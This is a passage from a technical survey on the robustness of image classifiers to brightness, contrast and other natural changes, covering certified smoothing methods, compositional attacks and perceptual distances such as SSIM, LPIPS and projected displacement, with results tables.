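Rounding then causes a problem, because a second gamma correction, applied to a picture already corrected and rounded to 256 levels, no longer gives exactly the result that the proof assumes. For powers between 0.71 and 1.33 on CIFAR-10, the paper estimates that the resulting error has an L2 size of at most 0.22 for about 90% of images. To cover this error, it adds pixel noise as a second layer of voting inside the first, so every random gamma setting needs its own set of noisy copies. Certified accuracy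 dropped significantly, partly because the extra computation meant using fewer gamma settings. Rounding also affects contrast changes, but it does no harm to a plain brightness shift, which it only moves to the nearest whole level.

### Later certificates

TSS needs a separate calculation for each transformation, and some corruptions have no convenient formula. Hao, Ying and colleagues (*GSmooth*, 2022) trained a second neural network to imitate the transformation. This network converts the image and the transformation's setting into two lists of numbers, adds them together and turns the sum into an altered picture. Because the network combines the lists by addition, Hao and colleagues could add noise at that step and prove a guarantee, which they reduced slightly to allow for errors in the imitation. This gave the first certificates for defocus blur and pixelation, at 25.0% and 45.3% on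 CIFAR-10. For brightness and contrast, which TSS could already handle, the results were almost the same (82.5% against 82.4%).

Korzh, Pautov and colleagues (2023), in *General Lipschitz*, kept to resolvable transformations but replaced the separate proofs with one numerical procedure. It estimates how quickly the vote could possibly shift as the settings move away from the original, and checks whether the leading answer would still have a majority at the edge of the range. They compared it with the earlier methods on 500 ImageNet photographs:

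| Allowed change | General Lipschitz | TSS | GSmooth | Muravev and Petiushko |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness within 0.4 | 69% | 68% | 67% | – |
| Contrast factor from 0.6 to 1.4 | 68% | – | 67% | 68% |
| Both of these | 62% | 59% | 62% | – |
| Gamma from 0.5 to 1 | 66% | – | – | 61% |
| Brightness within 0.2, moved by up to 56 pixels | 46% | 2% | – | – |
| Contrast factor from 0.8 to 1.2, moved by up to 25 pixels | 9% | – | – | – |

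For brightness and contrast, the methods are too close to rank on a sample of this size. In the last row, the contrast changes by up to 20%, which is milder than the change in the second row, but adding small sideways movements reduces certified accuracy from 68% to 9%. Korzh and colleagues explain that the random variations become too strong for the base network, so the right answer often gets fewer than half the votes, and their method can't certify anything without a majority. The classifier might still be fairly robust to these changes, even though the method can't certify that it is.

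### Several changes at once

Real pictures often change in several ways together, and the order can matter. Adding 0.2 to a pixel at 0.4 and then multiplying by 1.5 gives 0.9, while multiplying first gives 0.8. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022) extends robust training to combinations of hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation. The attack chooses both the order and the strengths of the changes. It finds the strengths much as an ordinary attack finds pixel changes, by repeatedly adjusting each one in the direction that raises the loss. The network then trains on the resulting images. Unlike smoothing, this method can handle changes that don't combine in a simple way, but it doesn't guarantee that the network will be robust.

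Other researchers define the changes with an image generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture. A small change to the list usually gives a slightly different but still natural picture. Stutz and colleagues used a generator to look for natural-looking handwriting that a classifier gets wrong. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) certifies classifiers for two changes of this kind. One moves the latent vector by a limited L2 distance, and the usual smoothing formula applies with the latent vector in place of the pixels. The other switches named attributes of the picture on or off, and the certificate gives the number of attributes that can be switched without changing the classifier's answer.

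They used these tests to compare ordinary classifiers with concept bottleneck models, which first predict attributes that a person can understand and then use them to choose a label. On pictures of birds, the concept models changed their answers more often at every strength tested, but only the difference with five attributes switched was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. On a set of ten broader classes, both kinds of model hardly ever changed their answers.

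A generator can represent changes that nobody could write as a formula, but its settings are harder to interpret. Unlike a brightness shift of 0.3, a latent distance of 0.3 has no everyday meaning. The true label is also less certain, since changing enough of a bird's attributes could turn it into another species. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by using only generated pictures on which both classifiers agree and treating the shared answer as the reference. Their results therefore measure whether answers stay the same, not whether they are correct. The researchers don't claim that the guarantees extend to images the generator can't produce.

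### Choosing the list and the ranges

Using transformations means listing every change that matters and choosing a range for each, whereas a norm ball requires choosing a norm and a budget. No mathematical test shows whether the list is complete. The 40% range is a round number, not a measurement of how much daylight varies or how much change people can tolerate. With clipping, it is too wide for the black cat on the dark sofa, which disappears at a shift of −0.25, and much too wide for a CT scan. It may be too narrow for a stop sign at night.

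The guarantee also covers only changes that fit the formula exactly. A brightness certificate covers a uniform shift but not a shadow across half of a stop sign, even a faint one. Li and colleagues can allow for small departures from the formula by adding pixel noise to the vote, and they report results for changes with an extra perturbation of L2 size up to 0.05. This is much smaller than the error from rounding pixel values alone, which is typically about 0.44 on an ImageNet photograph.

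The guarantee doesn't cover anything missing from the list. The classifier with 70.0% certified accuracy for brightness has no guarantee for a photograph that is both brighter and slightly tilted. For brightness changes within 20% combined with rotations within 30 degrees, Li and colleagues had to train and certify a different classifier, whose certified accuracy on ImageNet was 26.8%.

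## Distances based on perception or on class labels

A transformation range covers only the changes that someone has listed. Another approach still includes every image within a distance ε of the original, as in the usual definition, but replaces the norm with a different distance. This distance should be small between a photograph and a brighter version of it, and large between the photograph and a picture of something else. As Tramèr and colleagues pointed out, a distance that did this perfectly would solve the classification problem, so researchers use approximations. Most of these are designed to match how different two images look to people. A newer one, projected displacement, measures how far a change moves an image towards pictures of other classes.

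### SSIM

SSIM is the score that Wang and Bovik gave their altered photographs of Einstein. It multiplies three terms. If the original has mean μ and standard deviation s, and the altered image has mean μ′ and standard deviation s′, the terms are:

luminance = 2μμ′ / (μ² + μ′²)

contrast = 2ss′ / (s² + s′²)

structure = the correlation between matching pixel values

Each term equals 1 when the two images agree. Raising the mean from 0.5 to 0.6 gives a luminance term of 0.6/0.61, or 0.98, and leaves the other two at 1. Reducing the contrast to 0.4 times its original value gives a contrast term of 0.8/1.16, or 0.69. The structure term stays at 1 because light areas are still light and dark areas are still dark. Making both changes gives a score of 0.68. The luminance term depends on the ratio of the means, so the same shift of 0.1 lowers it much more in a dark picture. Raising the mean from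 0.05 to 0.15 gives a luminance term of 0.60.

Noise lowers the structure term. If the noise has standard deviation n and is unrelated to the picture, the contrast and structure terms multiply to 2s² / (2s² + n²). Programs normally compute SSIM in small windows and average the results, adding small constants to avoid dividing by nearly zero. Without those constants, noise of 17.6 levels gives a score of 0.51 in a smooth window where s is 0.05, and 0.94 in a busy one where s is 0.2. SSIM therefore reproduces the masking effect that Wang and Bovik described.

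SSIM works better as a threat model for brightness changes than for contrast changes. A minimum score of 0.98 allows the brightness shift of 0.1 (25 levels) but only about 2 levels of noise in the smooth window. To include a contrast factor of 0.4, the minimum has to fall to 0.69, which allows about 12 levels of noise in the smooth window and more in busier ones. An attacker could replace that noise with a pattern of the same size chosen to fool the classifier, which would probably make the test harder than the usual one at 8/255.

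### Comparing images inside a neural network

LPIPS, which Richard Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, compares what a neural network computes from two images. An image classifier such as AlexNet scans a picture with many small pattern detectors, arranged in layers. At each position in a layer, the detectors' outputs form a list of numbers. LPIPS scales each list to length 1 and compares it with the list at the same position for the other image. In the simplest version, all the scaled lists for image x, adjusted for the size of each layer, are joined into one long list φ(x), and the distance is:

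d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

The original version squares the differences and gives each detector a weight, fitted to people's judgements of which images look more alike.

The scaling may make the distance less sensitive to changes in contrast. Suppose two detectors output 3 and 4, which become 0.6 and 0.8 after scaling. If lower contrast halves the outputs to 1.5 and 2, the scaled values are still 0.6 and 0.8. In a real network the scaled values stay only roughly the same, because detectors add fixed amounts to their outputs and output zero for weak signals.

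DreamSim, from 2023, uses larger vision models that were pretrained on huge image collections and then fine-tuned to agree with people's judgements of similarity. It compares summaries of the whole image, so it can take more account of a scene's content and layout.

### Training with a perceptual budget

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) used LPIPS to define the neural perceptual threat model in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*. Ideally, their threat model would include every change that people can't see, but no program can measure that directly. It instead includes every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε, where d is the LPIPS distance and x is the original image. Training works as it does with a norm ball, but uses this set instead.

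The search for the worst image is harder, because no simple formula moves an image back to the nearest allowed one. Their strongest attack starts with a soft limit. It looks for the image that maximises

loss − λ × max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

so going over the budget carries a penalty. The attack starts with λ = 0.01 and multiplies it by ten after each round that ends outside the budget. After five rounds, it pulls the image back inside if necessary. For training, they used a faster version that runs one round and skips the last step, so some training images exceed the budget.

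They tested networks on 100 ImageNet classes against five attacks that the perceptual training had not used. An image counts in the last column only if the network withstood all five. The fifth attack, not shown separately, alters the image's JPEG compression:

| Training | Clean images | L-infinity | L2 | Warping | Recolouring | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
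| L-infinity | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| Recolouring | 90.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.3% | 0.0% |
| Perceptual | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |

The perceptual network did far better than the others against all five attacks together. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that the five kinds of change differ greatly in L2 and L-infinity size but have similar LPIPS distances, so one moderate LPIPS limit can cover them all. However, the network loses 16 points of accuracy on clean images. For someone who cares only about colour changes, the network trained on recolouring is better, with 69.3% accuracy under that attack and no loss on clean images.

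Robustness within the perceptual threat model itself remained very low. The strongest perceptual attack reduced the best network's accuracy to 2.4% on these ImageNet classes and 9.8% on CIFAR-10.

Common corruptions caused fewer additional errors overall in the perceptual network than in the networks trained on perturbations within norm balls. For the weather group, which includes brightness, its relative error on the ImageNet classes was 0.60, compared with 0.56 for ordinary training and 0.71 for L2 training. Laidlaw and colleagues don't report brightness separately, but these results give no evidence that perceptual training handles it better than ordinary training does.

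This may be because the threat model is about changes that people can't see. Laidlaw and colleagues showed people two images for a second each, with a quarter of a second between them, and asked whether they were the same. People noticed pixel changes of up to 4 levels 11% of the time, and recolouring of up to 0.06, or 15 levels, 42% of the time. A brightness shift of 25 levels would probably be at least as noticeable. A perfect measure of visibility with a budget near the limit of what people can see would therefore exclude most of the brightness changes that matter to a driver.

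### Agreement with people's ratings

In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues made 360 adversarial images by applying six attacks, at five strengths each, to 12 ImageNet photographs. Eighteen people viewed the images beside their originals and rated the damage from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible).

L-infinity agreed least with the ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.645 (1 would mean the same order), probably because it measures only the largest change, regardless of how many pixels changed. L2 reached 0.958, above SSIM's 0.939 and just below the best measure's 0.973. Fezza and colleagues conclude that norms are unsuitable for this purpose, but their figures hardly support this for L2, only for L-infinity. However, all six attacks add fine patterns to the pixels, and the images included no brightness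 or contrast changes, so the damage was similar enough that measuring its amount was sufficient to rank the images.

L2 distance predicts what people notice less well when the kinds of damage vary. Laidlaw and colleagues used seven attacks, including warping and recolouring, and compared the average distance for each attack and strength with how often people noticed the change. The correlation was 0.94 for LPIPS based on AlexNet. L2 did worse than LPIPS, even when LPIPS used an untrained network.

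In another common test, people see an original image and two damaged versions, and choose the version closer to the original. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) used 12,227 such cases in which everyone asked had agreed. L2 matched people's choice in 80% of cases, SSIM in 81% and LPIPS in 92%. Agreement is lower on the full collection, which includes cases where people disagreed. *E-LPIPS* (Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen, 2019) reports scores there of about 63% for L2 and SSIM, 69% to 70% for LPIPS and 73.9% for people.

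People in these tests judge how different images look, whereas Sharif and colleagues asked people to name the object. Good agreement between a distance and these judgments is therefore only indirect evidence that images close under that distance have the same label.

### Fooling the distance

LPIPS relies on a neural network, so an attacker can fool it in much the same way as a classifier. Kettunen and colleagues measured the LPIPS distance between a photograph and a slightly noisy copy. They then searched within that distance of the photograph for an image as similar as possible to an unrelated picture. The images they found looked very different from the photograph and were about 16 times as far from it in L2 as the noisy copy. They also found that changes that were hard to see could raise the LPIPS distance to about three times the average distance between unrelated photographs.

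An LPIPS ball can therefore contain pictures of something else and leave out near-copies of the original. How much the unwanted pictures matter depends on the attacker's goal. Laidlaw and colleagues designed their perceptual attacks to fool a classifier, not to change the picture's appearance. At the middle budget, people noticed a difference in 9% of images from one attack and 27% from the other. They also reported a difference in 4% of identical pairs. Most of the attacked images evidently still looked like the originals.

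Ghildyal and Liu tested how easily small changes reverse a distance's choice between two damaged images. They used cases where the distance had agreed with people, and altered the image it had judged closer until it preferred the other one. The pixel attack could change each value by up to about 4 levels. DISTS is a later learned distance that compares structure and texture separately:

| Distance | Agreed with people | Reversed by pixel attack | Reversed by changing one pixel |
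|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 80% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 81% | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92% | 78% | 82% |
| DISTS | 91% | 21% | 67% |

The attacks fairly often changed which image ranked as closer even under L2, because some pairs were already almost tied. LPIPS rankings were much easier to change. The DISTS results show that a metric can match human judgments without being as vulnerable as LPIPS, at least to the pixel attack.

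Kettunen and colleagues responded with E-LPIPS, which applies the same random transformation to both images, such as a small shift, a flip, a change of size or a dimming of the colours, and then measures the LPIPS distance. It averages the results over many transformations, at least 300 for a precise answer, so an attacker has to find a change that works for nearly all of them. The search for different-looking images got only 3 times as far as the noisy copy, instead of 16 times, and agreement with people stayed at 69%. Because both images are dimmed equally, this does not make the distance insensitive to a difference in brightness between them.

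Later tests were less favourable to E-LPIPS. Ghildyal and Liu made adversarial images for the AlexNet version of LPIPS and tested them on other distances. Their strongest combination of warping and pixel changes reversed 33% of E-LPIPS's correct choices, compared with 43% for the VGG version of LPIPS, which uses the same network as E-LPIPS. Warping alone reversed 21% for E-LPIPS and only 6% for the VGG version of LPIPS.

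*R-LPIPS* (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2023) applied robust training to the distance instead, fitting the LPIPS weights to people's choices while an attack altered one of the images. On images distorted by neural networks, an attack with a budget of 8/255 lowered LPIPS's agreement with people from 84% to 70%, and R-LPIPS's from 83% to 75%. On images with colour changes, R-LPIPS did no better than LPIPS under the same attack.

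Ghazanfari and colleagues also used R-LPIPS to attack the CIFAR-10 networks of Laidlaw and colleagues. Accuracy fell to 0.0% and 0.2%, compared with 2.1% and 9.8% under attacks that used ordinary LPIPS with the same budget of 0.5. The two budgets are probably not equivalent, because R-LPIPS gives lower values than LPIPS for small pixel changes, so a budget of 0.5 is likely to allow larger changes. Ghazanfari and colleagues show examples in which the changes are hard to see, but these are weaker evidence than ratings from people.

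Some of the same researchers then built LipSim, a distance with a proven guarantee. When an image changes, the summary its network produces moves no further than the image did in L2. Changing one of two images by an L2 size of 0.5 therefore changes the distance between their summaries by at most 0.5. This prevents a tiny change from producing a huge distance. Different-looking images can still be close together, since a network that gave every image the same summary would also satisfy the condition. The guarantee is also weak for a brightness shift, which is large in L2.

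### Projected displacement

Muthukumar and colleagues base their distance on class labels instead of appearance. They treat a change as dangerous only if it moves an image towards something with a different label. The exact version of their score compares how far a change goes in each dangerous direction with how far it would have to go to change the true label. A change that alters the true label always scores above 1. If changes are limited to a score of 1, a perfect classifier is therefore never counted as wrong, though it can be under a large norm ball.

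Nobody knows where the true labels change, so the practical version uses training images of other classes. If x̃ is one of these images, the score is:

score(x, δ) = the largest value, over all x̃, of max(⟨δ, x̃ − x⟩, 0) / (½ ‖x̃ − x‖₂²)

Here ⟨δ, x̃ − x⟩ is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries. It is large when the perturbation δ changes pixels in the same way as replacing x with x̃ would. A perturbation that moves x halfway to x̃ scores 1 against x̃. By the formula, an image scores below 1 exactly when it is closer in L2 distance to its own original than to any stored image from another class.

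Suppose there is only one such image, its mean is 0.2 higher than the original's, and the root-mean-square difference between the two is 0.35. A brightness shift of b then scores

b × 0.2 / (½ × 0.35²) = 3.27b

The number of pixels cancels out. A shift of 0.1 scores 0.33, which is well within the limit, although the usual norm balls exclude it. A shift of 0.4 scores 1.31, which is over the limit. Darkening the picture scores zero because it moves away from the brighter image. With many stored images, however, some would be darker than the original.

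The score for a contrast change depends more on which images are stored. Reducing the original's contrast to 0.4 scores 0.6 against an image with the same mean and spread but an unrelated pattern, and 1.2 against a plain grey image with the same mean. Since the largest score counts, one nearly uniform image from another class could rule out a contrast change that would otherwise be allowed.

### Testing projected displacement

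For ImageNet, Muthukumar and colleagues stored 50 training images from each class, so each original could be compared with 49,950 images from other classes. They applied 30 types of corruption, each at five strengths, to 5,000 validation images. They then compared the average scores for these corruptions with those for replacing an image with a photograph from another class.

Under L-infinity, many corrupted images were as far from the original as a completely different picture, so no limit could separate corruptions from photographs of other classes. Projected displacement and DreamSim both allowed a limit that included most corruptions and excluded those photographs. Even severe blur, noise and compression mostly had low projected displacement.

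Severe digital and weather corruptions still scored high. The digital group contains brightness, contrast, saturation and elastic stretching. Its average score was 0.41 at the mildest strength, 1.25 at the middle one and 2.02 at the strongest. The weather group, which here contains snow, frost and fog, rose from 0.89 to 2.30. The scores for one photograph of a lionfish at the strongest settings show how the distances differ:

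| Change | L-infinity (limit 0.5) | Projected displacement (limit 1) | DreamSim (limit 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.47 | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| Contrast | 0.60 | 1.54 | 0.48 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Motion blur | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Photograph of another class | 0.90 | 3.30 | 0.64 |

DreamSim accepts the brightened lionfish and rejects the noisy one, while projected displacement does the opposite. Muthukumar and colleagues say that severe digital and weather corruptions tend to remove most of the information in a picture. This is fair for the strongest contrast setting but less convincing for brightness, because Li and colleagues' ordinary network still recognised more than half of the brightened photographs.

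The limit of 1 can also fail for milder corruptions. In the rose hip example, noise scored 0.82, motion blur 1.30 and the saturation change 0.38. The blurred picture still shows a rose hip, but its score exceeds the limit.

Muthukumar and colleagues also retested classifiers from the RobustBench leaderboard. They ran AutoAttack with an L-infinity budget of 16/255, four times the usual ImageNet budget, and then shrank each perturbation until it also met a limit on projected displacement. Robust accuracy rose from 0.25 to 0.32 for the best classifier, ConvNeXt-L, and from 0.04 to 0.17 for XCiT-L12.

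The classifiers had not improved. The new rule allows fewer perturbations, so robust accuracy can only stay the same or rise. Shrinking a perturbation after the attack is also a weaker test than searching only among the allowed perturbations from the start, and Muthukumar and colleagues acknowledge that attacks adapted to the new rule would often give lower robust accuracy.

The limit on projected displacement in this test was also 16/255, or about 0.06, instead of 1. A limit of 1 would have excluded almost nothing, because a perturbation within the L-infinity budget has an L2 size of at most 24 on an ImageNet photograph and so scores at most 0.36 against an image with a root-mean-square difference of 0.35. Both the lower limit and the L-infinity budget would exclude the brightness shift of 0.1 in the worked example, so the rise to 0.32 is not evidence about brightness or contrast.

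### Raw pixels and stored images

Projected displacement has practical advantages over learned distances. It needs no human ratings of images and no pretrained network, and its allowed set has a simple shape with flat sides, so a program can move a perturbation back into it. If someone marks the pixels that belong to the object, the score can also ignore the rest. In one example, this lowered the score for a corruption of the background alone from 1.4 to 0 and raised the score for a corruption of the object from 0.68 to 1.78.

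Its main weakness is that it still measures directions in raw pixels. The test with photographs of other classes was easy because replacing the whole picture is a huge change. Tramèr and colleagues turned a goldfinch into a pineapple with an L2 change of only 19. If the stored images all differ from the original by a root-mean-square amount of 0.35, each is about 136 away in L2. Even a change directly towards one of them would then score at most 2 × 19/136, or 0.28. Turning the goldfinch into a pineapple would therefore count as a safe change, and a classifier that recognised the pineapple would be marked wrong. Marking the object's pixels should help in this case, because the comparison would then leave out the background.

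The score also depends on which images are stored. Yang and colleagues found duplicate pictures with conflicting labels in their subset of ImageNet. If an original has a near-copy stored under another label, the distance to that copy is tiny, so even a faint change towards it gets a very high score. The 50 images for each class are chosen by starting with a random one and repeatedly adding the image least like those already chosen. This favours unusual pictures, perhaps including the nearly empty ones that rule out contrast changes. To run the same test, two laboratories would have to share all 50,000 stored pictures as well as the limit.
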